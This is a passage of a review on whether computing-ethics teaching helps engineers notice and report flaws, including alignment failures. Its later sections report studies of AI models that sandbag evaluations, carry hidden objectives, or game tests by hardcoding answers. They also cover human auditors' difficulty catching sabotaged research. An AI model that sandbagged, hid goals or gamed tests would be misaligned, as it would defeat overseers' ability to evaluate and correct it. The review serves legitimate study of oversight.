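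In the second survey, people who had completed a computing ethics or professionalism course scored higher on personal effectiveness, which is confidence in one's ability to discuss ethical issues and uphold ethical standards in software work (beta 0.30). Beta is a standardized measure of association, on a different scale from *d*, where 0 means no relationship and values further from 0 mean a stronger one. They were also more likely to believe that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns (beta 0.27).

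But they also scored higher on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve every problem (beta 0.17). One statement used to measure it is that large enough datasets can overcome any bias in how people collected them. That belief would be dangerous with CoinRun. A million more levels with the coin at the far right would not have taught the agent to look for the coin, because the team needed different levels. If ethics courses do encourage techno-solutionism, they could make engineers more confident and also slightly worse at catching misgeneralization.

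Padiyath and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their data cannot show that ethics courses increased people's faith in technology or in themselves. People who already had more of both may have been more likely to take a course. The survey also covered only dedicated courses, so it did not test ethics teaching embedded in other courses.

The study asked people with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical concern at work. Those who valued ethics education more were slightly more likely to say yes (beta 0.13), while techno-solutionism made no significant difference. Padiyath and colleagues therefore link courses to attitudes, and some attitudes to noticing concerns, but not courses directly to noticing. All their measures were self-reported, so their findings about courses are limited to reported confidence and attitudes.

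### What students notice when they analyse a system

Written analysis is a better test than a rating scale, because students have to come up with the problems themselves. *Principles Matter* (Petelka, Finn and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-week computer-security course, with 138 students, that built ethics into its assignments. Early on, groups chose a security technology, identified the people involved and the power relationships between them, and wrote questions for an ethicist. The researchers condensed more than 150 questions into seven, such as whether parents have a right to monitor their children's use of technology, and each student later answered one.

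Each student also worked with one of three sets of ethical principles. Six of the ten students whose answers used the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a set of commitments that emphasizes histories of inequality, discussed the consequences for marginalized groups. So did two of the eight who used the capabilities approach, a general human-rights framework, but none of the eight who used the Menlo Report, which sets out research ethics for computer security. The 26 students were volunteers and the numbers are small, but the wide gap suggests that students mostly found the problems their materials directed them to. If so, engineers whose safety course covers three kinds of failure might look for those and miss others.

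None of the students wrote as someone responsible for the situation. They discussed what governments and companies should do. Petelka and colleagues think this may be partly because none of the questions asked students what they would do themselves. The evidence comes from a written scenario, and even there students didn't have to choose an action of their own. A safety assignment could avoid this problem by making the student the engineer who has to approve the release.

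*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) came closer to evaluating ethics taught throughout a machine-learning course. It studied a graduate course at the University of Colorado Boulder that had ethics questions in all four homework assignments, as well as lectures on fairness and on explaining a model's decisions. In a team project, students built a system to detect depression from speech, checked it for bias and privacy leaks, and experimented with ways to reduce the bias.

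Thirty-eight students answered the survey at the start and 66 at the end, with 33 answering both times. Their ratings of 28 statements about AI ethics did not change significantly. The researchers also gave them three short descriptions of AI systems, told them they were reviewing the algorithm, and asked for questions, concerns or comments. The instructions did not mention ethics, although the 28 statements in the same survey were a strong hint.

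At the end of the course, students raised about as many themes as at the start (1.74 on average, versus 1.69), but the average depth of their discussion rose from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3, a small but statistically significant gain. The students seem to have become slightly better at understanding ethical issues, but not at noticing them. The study had no control group, and the researchers could not tell whether students had used AI to write their answers.

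One description, of an algorithm that estimates lung damage from COVID-19, was unusually relevant to misgeneralization. The developers had trained the algorithm on X-rays from a single private hospital, but radiologists would use it in many settings. A good reviewer would ask whether it works on patients from elsewhere, much as a good tester of CoinRun would move the coin. The researchers classed concerns about unrepresentative training data under fairness, but left that theme out of the analysis because the people scoring the answers agreed on its depth only about half the time. So the study cannot show whether the course made students better at raising this concern.

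The most direct test of whether students notice ethical concerns without prompting comes from a standalone course. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who took a technology-ethics course with 315 similar students who did not. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial-recognition software. The first two descriptions left out any ethical concerns and the last two spelled them out. To avoid prompting students, the researchers asked directly about ethics only after students had answered other questions about the first two products.

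Across all the products, students who took the course rated the products as more of an ethical issue, averaging 5.77 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.20 for the other students. But the researchers report no significant difference when the product descriptions did not label the harm. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that one course may not be enough for students with little work experience.

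Other results in the study are a little more favourable. Students from the course were more likely to use words such as "fairness" or "bias" when they listed what a developer should consider, whether or not the description had raised a concern. Their advantage in the ratings did not differ detectably between descriptions that raised a concern and those that did not. However, these students had chosen to take an ethics course, and after a semester they may well have guessed what the survey was about. Foster-Hanson and colleagues have some evidence that a course makes students think of ethics more readily, but little that it helps them find a particular hidden harm.

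### How many students get any of this?

Dougherty cites coverage figures from studies published years apart. The 12% figure for technical machine-learning courses is from Saltz and colleagues (2019), so the share may have risen a lot since. The 33% figure for required standalone courses is from Weichert and colleagues (2025), and the 55% figure for ethics in either format is from Barkhuff and Zegura.

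Even the 12% may overstate how much students learned, because a course with a single session on biased data would count. Still, machine learning gets more attention than many other computing subjects. Dougherty cites a review of 100 papers on teaching computing ethics, which were concentrated in machine learning and a few other areas. Dougherty found almost nothing for courses on the theory of computation.

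One of Dougherty's proposals for those courses is close to alignment. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. After proving it, a lecturer could ask students which real products would have to do this to work as claimed. Dougherty's examples include automated code review and verifying that an AI system is aligned. The discussion could take 15 minutes and would teach students to distrust total guarantees, but the paper does not test whether it works.

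### When acting on a value has a cost

Abdalla and colleagues studied the search for a first job, a decision that has real consequences for students, unlike expressing values on a questionnaire. They surveyed 129 computer-science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes that required some form of ethics teaching. Respondents ranked pay as the most important of six considerations and ethical concerns as the least.

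Some survey respondents had applied to companies whose work conflicted with their concerns. For example, someone might object to their work having military uses but have applied to a company with military contracts. These respondents were shown examples of what the company had done and asked whether this changed their decision. Only 55% said it made them less likely to apply. Among those who would not change their minds, about a fifth said prestige and salary mattered more. Others argued that every large company does such things or that someone else would take the job anyway, and some were desperate for any work.

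These were real applications with something at stake, so the study is closer to conduct at work than the attitude surveys are. It still provides little evidence about the effect of ethics teaching, because it had no comparison group of students without that teaching, who might have given worse answers. It is also a harsher test than reporting a flaw in a model, which is normally part of the job, because turning down an employer can mean giving up a career. Graduates who wouldn't give up a salary for their values might still report a flaw, though perhaps not if the report threatened a launch.

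In the same survey, 22% of final-year students and recent graduates were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was typical in their field. An engineer who wrongly believes that colleagues don't care has less reason to speak up. Abdalla and colleagues did not test a way to correct this misunderstanding, but a lecturer could easily poll the class anonymously and show everyone the results.

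## Do engineers who were taught public responsibility notice and report more at work?

Engineers who remember learning in engineering classes about their duties to the public are more likely to say that they have noticed an ethical issue at work, and that they did something about it. This evidence is closer to conduct at work than test scores are, but it comes from a survey, so it cannot show that the classes caused the difference. Many ethical issues at work also have nothing to do with alignment failures.

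### A national survey of engineers

In *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), the sociologist Erin Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli analysed a survey of a representative sample of practising US engineers. They compared four places where engineers might have learned about their responsibilities for public welfare: engineering classes, other parts of college, the workplace and professional societies. They used regression, which estimates how strongly two things are related while accounting for other differences between people.

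Engineers who had this teaching in engineering classes were more likely to understand their responsibility to protect public health and safety, and to see ethics and social consequences as important in their jobs. They were also more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on a concern. Teaching in the other three places had comparatively little effect. Nearly a third of the engineers had never had any of this teaching.

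*Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, which Cech co-wrote for The Conversation, reports that among more than 500 employed engineers, those with formal teaching were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52% more likely to have taken action. The article does not specify whether "more likely" refers to probabilities or to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

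Whether the 30% increase applies to probability or odds makes a modest difference here. Suppose 25 of every 100 engineers without the teaching had noticed an issue, which is plausible because just over a quarter of the whole sample had met a concerning situation. Among engineers with the teaching, about 33 of every 100 would have noticed one if the probability were 30% higher, or about 30 if the odds were 30% higher. The teaching is therefore associated with roughly five to eight more engineers in every 100 noticing an issue, which is worth having, though most engineers would still report nothing.

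Some of the difference in action presumably follows from the difference in noticing. Suppose both figures are probabilities that apply to all engineers, and 15 of the 25 engineers without the teaching who noticed an issue (60%) also acted. Then about 23 of the 33 with the teaching who noticed one (70%) would have acted. On these assumptions, the teaching would be associated both with noticing an issue and with acting after noticing, but more strongly with noticing.

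### Could something other than the classes explain this?

Students who already cared about the public may have chosen courses or universities that taught public responsibility, and would have noticed more problems at work anyway. The kind of engineering matters too, because someone who studied bridge design might have heard more about public safety and then taken a job where safety problems come up every month.

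Many of these engineers left college long ago and may not remember accurately what they were taught. An engineer who once had to decide whether to report a manager is more likely to remember a lecture about reporting than a colleague who heard the same lecture and never needed it. The survey could then link teaching to experience at work even if the teaching had no effect. Cech and Finelli recognized this problem in an earlier survey and used hypothetical dilemmas to avoid it.

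Engineers who were taught public responsibility might also call more problems ethical issues. Suppose two engineers each discover that test questions have leaked into the data used to train a model. One calls it an ethical issue because customers will trust the inflated score, while the other calls it a bug. Both fix it, but a survey about ethical issues would count only the first engineer, even though the two did equally well for the purpose of catching alignment failures.

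One result counts against the simpler versions of these objections. In *Educating People-First Engineers*, a University of Michigan College of Engineering interview with both researchers, Cech says engineering courses were the only setting with a "robust connection" to how engineers understood their responsibilities. If concerned engineers just remembered more teaching of every kind, teaching at work and in professional societies should also be linked to noticing more. Joining a professional society is voluntary, so self-selection should be especially strong there.

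That pattern doesn't rule out differences between universities or branches of engineering, which would show up mainly in engineering classes. The classes probably had some effect, but a smaller one than 30% and 52% suggest.

### What the survey says about format

The survey result favours teaching ethics in engineering classes over leaving it to a philosophy department or an employer. It does not show whether a dedicated engineering-ethics class works better than ethics modules inside a circuits class, since both are engineering classes.

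Cech's explanation somewhat favors embedding public welfare in technical classes. It is close to an argument Li and Fu reviewed, that covering the subject there signals that it is part of engineering. Companies, by contrast, have reasons not to teach employees to question the company's actions. Finelli tried embedding in a circuits class, covering conflict minerals along with capacitors, which can contain them. Some students were very interested, while others objected that a technical class was the wrong place for the subject.

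In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) examined formats of ethics teaching separately, but measured students' beliefs rather than their conduct. They asked 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China what ethics teaching they had received and how important three things were to a successful engineering career. An odds ratio above 1 means that students who had received the teaching tended to give higher ratings.

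| What students rated | Modules in other classes | Dedicated technical-ethics course |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1.76* | 1.38 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1.21* | 1.15 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1.49* | 1.46* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results. Frye and Streiner conclude that modules are the most effective format, but the table supports this only weakly. Modules have the higher figure in each row, but two of the three gaps are tiny, and a result that reaches significance isn't necessarily different from one that just misses it. The students were near the start of their degrees and took the survey only once. Americans gave the highest ratings in all three rows, so if they had also encountered more modules, nationality could explain some of the apparent benefit.

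### Dilemmas assigned at random

In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning* (2022), Cech, Finelli and two colleagues gave 120 employed US engineers a hypothetical situation to react to. They recruited the engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each engineer imagined working on a phone camera for facial recognition and being the only one to find out that the boss was falsifying data.

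Each engineer read one of four versions, assigned at random. The false data concerned the toxicity of the camera's materials, how well the camera worked on darker skin, whether it complied with disability law, or how many people in the division had reported sexual harassment. The engineers' classes were not assigned at random, so the comparison between engineers with and without the teaching is only a correlation.

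The engineers rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how much agreement differed between engineers who remembered being taught a topic as undergraduates and those who did not, adjusted for education, experience, gender, race, birthplace and the version of the dilemma.

| Statement, paraphrased | Taught ethical responsibilities | Taught public welfare | Taught consequences of design |
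|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it is outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| Colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

The first row shows a large difference, up to a whole point on a five-point scale, which suggests that the teaching may change what engineers see as part of their job. The evidence about reporting is much weaker. According to the paper's abstract, engineers who had the teaching were less likely to be uncomfortable about reporting, but none of the six results in the bottom two rows was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

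In the second row, engineers who were taught public responsibility agreed less that this sort of thing happens all the time. If they simply saw ethical issues everywhere, they might be expected to agree more. Cech and Finelli read the statement as a way of playing down the incident, which is also plausible.

In the randomized part of the study, engineers who read the harassment version agreed more strongly that reporting was outside their comfort zone than those who read the toxicity version, by 0.97 points. Those who read the disability version also agreed more strongly than the toxicity group, by 0.64 points. The subject of the problem therefore changed people's comfort by more than any difference associated with the teaching. Reward hacking may be easier to report than any of the four problems in the study, since the report is usually about a model's behavior rather than a boss's.

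None of the versions tested noticing. The scenario announced the falsified data in its second paragraph.

### Teaching people how to intervene

Engineers can recognize a problem without knowing whom to tell. Cech's team interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most could name dangers of AI, but many felt unequipped to respond to them. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?"

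*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes a course meant to fill that gap. The course was a one-credit elective at Michigan in autumn 2024, and its 16 students met for two hours a week over seven weeks. The first two weeks covered engineers' responsibilities, and the next two covered what stops people from acting on them, such as corporate ethics teaching that focuses on avoiding lawsuits.

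In the last, practical part, students analyzed published opinion articles and then wrote their own. They also learned about legal protections for whistleblowers and the risks of reporting. Groups planned how they would report several examples of wrongdoing, with options ranging from telling a supervisor to contacting a regulator.

After the course, students worried significantly more about how technology affects privacy and security. Their answers to other questions also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly, which is unsurprising with 16 people. Several students wrote that they now knew their options and how to use them. The study had no control group, and nobody has tracked the students into their jobs.

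Cech and Finelli suspect that the results understate the benefit, because students who choose such a course probably care about the subject already and have less room to improve. That may be right for attitudes, but keen students might well gain more than reluctant ones when learning how to report something.

The researchers consider the standalone format a weakness, citing a 2012 study by Finelli and colleagues in which ethics teaching integrated into engineering courses influenced students' ethical development more than standalone teaching did. They suggest that the three parts could go into existing courses. The whistleblowing exercise would be easy to adapt to machine learning. Students could be given a suspicious evaluation result two days before a release and asked to work out who can delay the release and what evidence that person would need.

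### A code of ethics made no visible difference

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reminding people of ethical principles changes their ethical decisions. The participants were 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers. The code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing.

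Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with the option to open the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in 11 situations involving issues such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. The code made no significant difference to participants' choices in any situation, for students or professionals.

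One situation was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official inspection. This is close to reward hacking, except that people deliberately wrote the software to cheat. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The experiment was fairly small, and the margin of error on that comparison is about 19 percentage points either way, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The control group had also just heard about strong ethical standards, so McNamara and colleagues tested only whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics.

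Even so, a course might succeed where a reminder fails. Of the 105 professionals, 100 already said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organization, so most didn't need persuading. A code repeats principles that people accept, without showing how they apply to the file in front of them. A course gives students time to practise applying those principles to many cases. It can also change what they regard as their job, whereas someone who thinks that emissions are the legal department's problem can agree with everything in a code and still think so.

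The two kinds of study may instead disagree because they differ in quality. The code experiment assigned people at random and found no effect, while the studies favouring teaching relied on what people remembered. Teaching might also show no effect in a randomized trial, but nobody has run one that follows engineers into work.

McNamara and colleagues did find better choices among students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognized any news stories. None of these 19 students was willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with, but the result is consistent with the idea that teaching through memorable failures helps. A student who knows the CoinRun story might be quicker to check whether something else always coincided with the goal during training.

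### Concern for the public falls during an engineering degree

Cech's earlier research suggests that the rest of an engineering degree works against an ethics module. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who began engineering in 2003 at four US institutions, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their first and third years, the students rated how important three things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5.

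| What students rated | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

Students continued to endorse ethics in general, but their interest in how technology behaves once people have it fell the most. That kind of curiosity leads someone to test a model under new conditions. A later analysis of 326 students, which followed graduates until 18 months after they left college, found that their concern did not recover once they were at work.

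In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech attributes the decline to three beliefs that students pick up: that engineers should keep social questions out of technical work, that technical skills are worth more than social ones, and that people generally succeed or fail on merit. The third belief makes questions about who gets hurt seem out of place, because disadvantage looks like people's own fault.

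Students who thought their programmes stressed ethical and social issues later held stronger public-welfare beliefs. For each extra point of perceived emphasis, they rated the importance of understanding the consequences of technology about 0.35 points higher. Cech describes the link as causal, which goes too far, because the students themselves rated the emphasis, and those who cared about ethics may have noticed more of it. Perceived emphasis also explained little of the variation in how much individual students' beliefs changed. The study did not compare engineering students with students in other subjects, so some of the decline in these beliefs may also happen to students outside engineering.

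If the decline is real, an evaluation of ethics teaching without a control group could miss a benefit. Suppose students on a course with embedded ethics rate the consequences of technology at 4.4 in both their first and third years. A before-and-after survey would show no effect. But if similar students without the teaching fell to 3.9, the teaching would have prevented a substantial loss.

In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview published by the National Society of Professional Engineers, Cech proposes adding graded public-welfare questions to ordinary technical homework and exams. Cech also describes a laboratory developing facial-recognition software to help autistic children learn to read emotions. When high-school students visited, several couldn't get it to work, and one said it didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory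 was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone with darker skin. A homework question asking who would use the software, and whether the developers had tested it on people like them, would have covered both fairness and testing.

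## When do machine-learning practitioners notice a hidden flaw?

People find a flaw in a model most reliably when they already suspect that particular flaw and have a way to test for it. A general warning that something may be wrong helps much less. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted flaws and recorded who found them, so it is more relevant to catching alignment failures than any attitude survey would be. None of these experiments tested a course, but they identify conditions that help people notice flaws, and a course can supply only some of those conditions.

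The experiments from before 2025 used image-recognition models and tools that are now out of date. They are still useful evidence about people, but not about what current tools can do.

### A cue during the work

Boyd asked 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a project. The project was for a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs of faces that they had not seen before. Boyd had selected the photographs so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men, which could make a facial-recognition model less accurate for women and people who are not white.

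Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet, a standard document that describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its creators collected it. After the task, Boyd interviewed participants, moving from general questions to specific ones, and asked about ethics only in the last question.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
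|---|---|---|
| During the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Only in answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The person who never raised an issue was also the only one who did not open the datasheet. But with so few people, a gap at least this large in favour of datasheets would turn up about 15% of the time even if they made no difference. The study also does not really support the claim in Boyd's abstract that people with datasheets noticed issues earlier, because Boyd found the exact moment of noticing too unclear to compare times.

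The datasheet also gave participants part of the answer, stating that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. Even so, only five of the 11 people with a datasheet raised the problem of biased training data during the task, compared with four of the 12 without one. The datasheet made little difference on this flaw, which is the planted flaw most similar to a cause of misgeneralization.

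A cue can make a practitioner think about possible harm, but it may not be enough to reveal a flaw in the data. One participant skimmed the datasheet and joked about not caring about its restrictions, then read that nobody had analysed how the project might affect the people in the photographs, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Another had no datasheet but mentioned Coded Bias, a project about bias in facial recognition, before opening the photographs, then called them "almost uniformly distributed". Although this participant knew about the general problem, they missed that the set was 89% white, which counting the faces would have revealed.

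Once Boyd asked directly about ethics, all but one of the participants could name an issue. Most evidently had the knowledge but lacked a reason to use it. Asking about ethics at every design review might therefore help, although Boyd warns that people may get into the habit of answering "no" and suggests asking at irregular intervals instead.

The issues were also familiar, which probably helped. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. An engineer asked a similar question about a less well-known kind of failure may have much less to say.

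### Knowing what to look for

*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could discover that a model relied on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. The paper's motivating example is a model that seems to detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

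They created such models on purpose. They took all the training images in one category and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then trained a model on the altered data. To check that the model had really learned the signal, they took images that the model did not assign to that category, added the signal, and measured how often the model changed its answer to the category. For a signal *c* and a category *j*, the "spurious score" is:

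score(*c*, *j*) = P(model answers *j* after *c* is added | model did not answer *j* before)

Suppose all the beagles in the training images had a tag. If adding the tag to 100 photographs of other breeds makes the model label 90 of them as beagles, the score is 0.9. The researchers treated a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and category.

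They then asked 200 people to assess models that recognized dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers assigned people at random to two groups, and told only one of the groups explicitly about potential spurious signals. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation:

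- SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image that matter most to the prediction.
- TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a tag.
- Influence functions find the training images that had the most effect on how the model handles a given image.

The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
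|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A good method would keep ratings of the normal model high and lower ratings of the faulty one to 1 or 2. Only TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating below the midpoint, and only among people who knew about the possible signals. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who did not know about them. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to stop a release, but slightly harsh, because the explanations did make people hesitate. Those who saw any of them gave the faulty model a 3 instead of a 4, a statistically significant drop.

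In the top row, people who had been warned about the possible signals but saw only predictions still gave the faulty model a 4, so the warning didn't help without evidence to check it against. They also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests that a warning can make people suspicious of the wrong model.

Even TCAV detects only some flaws. In separate tests without participants, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested specifically for blur. An engineer also has to think of a possible flaw before testing for it. Checking whether a model relies on a hospital tag, for example, requires thinking of the tag and collecting images that contain it. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the scores did not reveal that the model was relying on something else.

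The study doesn't show how well professionals would do, because the reported ratings combine all participants. About half had trained a model, but only 30 described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

### Being told is different from having been taught

A model that relies on a tag has misgeneralized in much the same way as the CoinRun agent, which learned to go to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can test for it, but one who doesn't will see only an excellent score.

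The informed participants in the study heard about possible spurious signals during the task itself. An engineer who took a course two years ago knows only that models sometimes rely on such signals. That engineer has to remember the idea while busy with something else, work out what the signal might be in a particular dataset (the camera, the time of day, the file format), and choose a way to test for it. The informed participants' result is therefore close to the best that a lecture on spurious signals could achieve, and most engineers would probably do worse.

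Practice might do better than a lecture because students could rehearse the hardest step, thinking of possible flaws. Before looking at a model's score, they could list everything that coincides with the right answer in the training data and then design a test that separates two of those things. No experiment appears to have measured whether this exercise helps people find a flaw later.

Students would also need to learn to distrust their first guess. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 images, along with a model's results at recognizing an object in them. The students described the kind of image they thought caused errors, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then tested each guess on new images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on images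 of that kind than on images of the object in general.

Only 51% of the students' 136 testable guesses were correct. The share was 35% when students saw a random selection of the model's errors, 49% when one software tool had grouped the images, and 73% when a second tool had grouped them. Only the second tool was significantly better than the random selection.

A guess that fitted the images well was no more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a tool's group matched the student's description, 60% of guesses were correct, compared with 61% of all guesses based on the tools' groups. For 30% of the tools' groups, three students also looked at the same images and came up with three different explanations. An engineer who stops at a convincing explanation will therefore often fix the wrong problem. Checking a guess against new data is an ordinary technical skill, and a lecturer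 could require it in any assignment that asks why a model fails.

### A general warning is not enough

The best recent experiment is reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). An expert carried out 10 research projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning carried out 104 audits of these projects, spending 90 minutes on each. They had the code, the results, a detailed log of the work and help from AI models, and they could run their own experiments. The researchers told them that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, but not how, and asked for five guesses about the method.

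The auditors did little better than chance. In comparisons between one audit of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was the more suspicious 59% of the time (margin of error 37% to 77%), while guessing would give 50%. The auditors' probability estimates were slightly less accurate, by a standard measure, than answering "50%" every time.

They were also poor at finding the specific flaws. They fully identified a flaw on 17% of the occasions when they could have done so, and partly identified it on another 9%. Of the 33 flaws, 16 escaped every auditor completely. (The best AI models probably did better. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32%, without running any experiments.)

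False alarms would be an even bigger problem in ordinary work, where deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer. The auditors thought sabotage more likely than not in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones. If a company had 10,000 projects, 100 of them sabotaged, auditors would at those rates flag about 55 of the sabotaged projects and about 3,435 of the honest ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged.

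In Boyd's study, nearly everyone named an issue when asked a general question, but here, auditors who had a general warning still missed most of the flaws. This is probably because people associate facial recognition in a shop with a few well-known worries, whereas a machine-learning experiment can go wrong in hundreds of ways. Alignment failures are usually more like the flaws in an experiment. An engineer who is told to "check for misgeneralization" still has to work out what the model might have learned instead of the intended behavior.

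Auditors who found one flaw did not necessarily find the others. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified the same serious flaw, but none found the other two serious ones. The expert had run a comparison late in that project, expecting no real difference, but the result pointed directly to the flaw that all five identified.

Noticing a flaw did not always lead to the right judgment. One auditor correctly described what was wrong with a project but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%. In a company, an engineer who made the same judgment might mention the problem in passing and approve the release.

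One expert hid these flaws on purpose, and that person's methods may not be typical. Accidental failures could be easier to find, since nobody is trying to disguise them. But reviewers at work rarely hear that there is an even chance of a serious problem, and they rarely have 90 minutes set aside to look for one.

There is no comparable count for reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) created programming tasks in which coding agents can easily cheat, for example by hardcoding the test cases. They had people review the results to check how well automated detectors worked, but did not measure how often a busy engineer would miss the cheating.

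### Access to the evidence

Some flaws are invisible to anyone who can only read a model's answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic demonstrated this with an exercise about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. They took inspiration from an exercise earlier that year, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a language model for a hidden objective.

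In the sandbagging exercise, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were normal apart from harmless quirks. A second team of three or four people had to tell them apart. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train the models further. In that time they classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and mislabeling all three normal models as sandbagging.

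The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training revealed a sandbagging model they had missed, because even a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities. But some normal models also improved with training, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team ended with two of the five right.

Better access therefore produced better evidence, but the team still had to interpret it. The exercise involved only one team of investigators and a few models, so it can't provide a general success rate. The models' makers were also trying to fool the investigators. In an easier practice round, where the makers put little effort into this, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) has since made such tests easier to repeat by releasing 56 models with hidden behaviours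 and an automated investigator to examine them.

On an ordinary engineering team, even a well-taught engineer will miss some failures if they have only a summary of test scores. A course could teach students to ask for more, such as the training data, the full transcripts or permission to run a new test, but whether they get it depends on their employer.

Even when reviewers have full access to a paper's code, they may not read it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert wrote that they don't regularly read code because it would take so much time. In another case, an AI reviewer found an apparent error in the raw code that would make the paper's core data wrong, and an expert thought a human reviewer would not have opened that code. An expert also confirmed an AI reviewer's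 claim of data leakage, which usually means that a model had access to information about the test answers during training. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often reviewers skip the code.

### Time, experience and trust

Extra time helped Shenoy and colleagues' auditors only a little. Out of 155 cases in which an auditor could have identified a flaw, the auditors had fully identified it in 22 after half an hour, 27 after an hour, and still 27 after an hour and a half. Some auditors abandoned correct answers, and only 13 of the 22 answers that were fully correct after half an hour were still fully correct at the end.

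Adding people looked more useful than adding time. With half credit for partial answers, a single 90-minute audit scored 25% on the serious flaws, while three half-hour audits by different people scored a combined 39%. The combined score assumes that somebody could pick the right answers out of all the wrong ones, and the auditors had not planned for a half-hour audit. Still, the result is encouraging for teams whose members have learned to look for different things.

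Auditors did not clearly improve with practice either, even though they learned the correct answer after each project. The researchers could compare performance with experience for 15 auditors, and they found no clear link. Both findings rest on very few people, and most auditors completed only a few audits, so this is weak evidence that a whole course of practice would not help. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that general experience with machine learning is enough to notice a hidden flaw.

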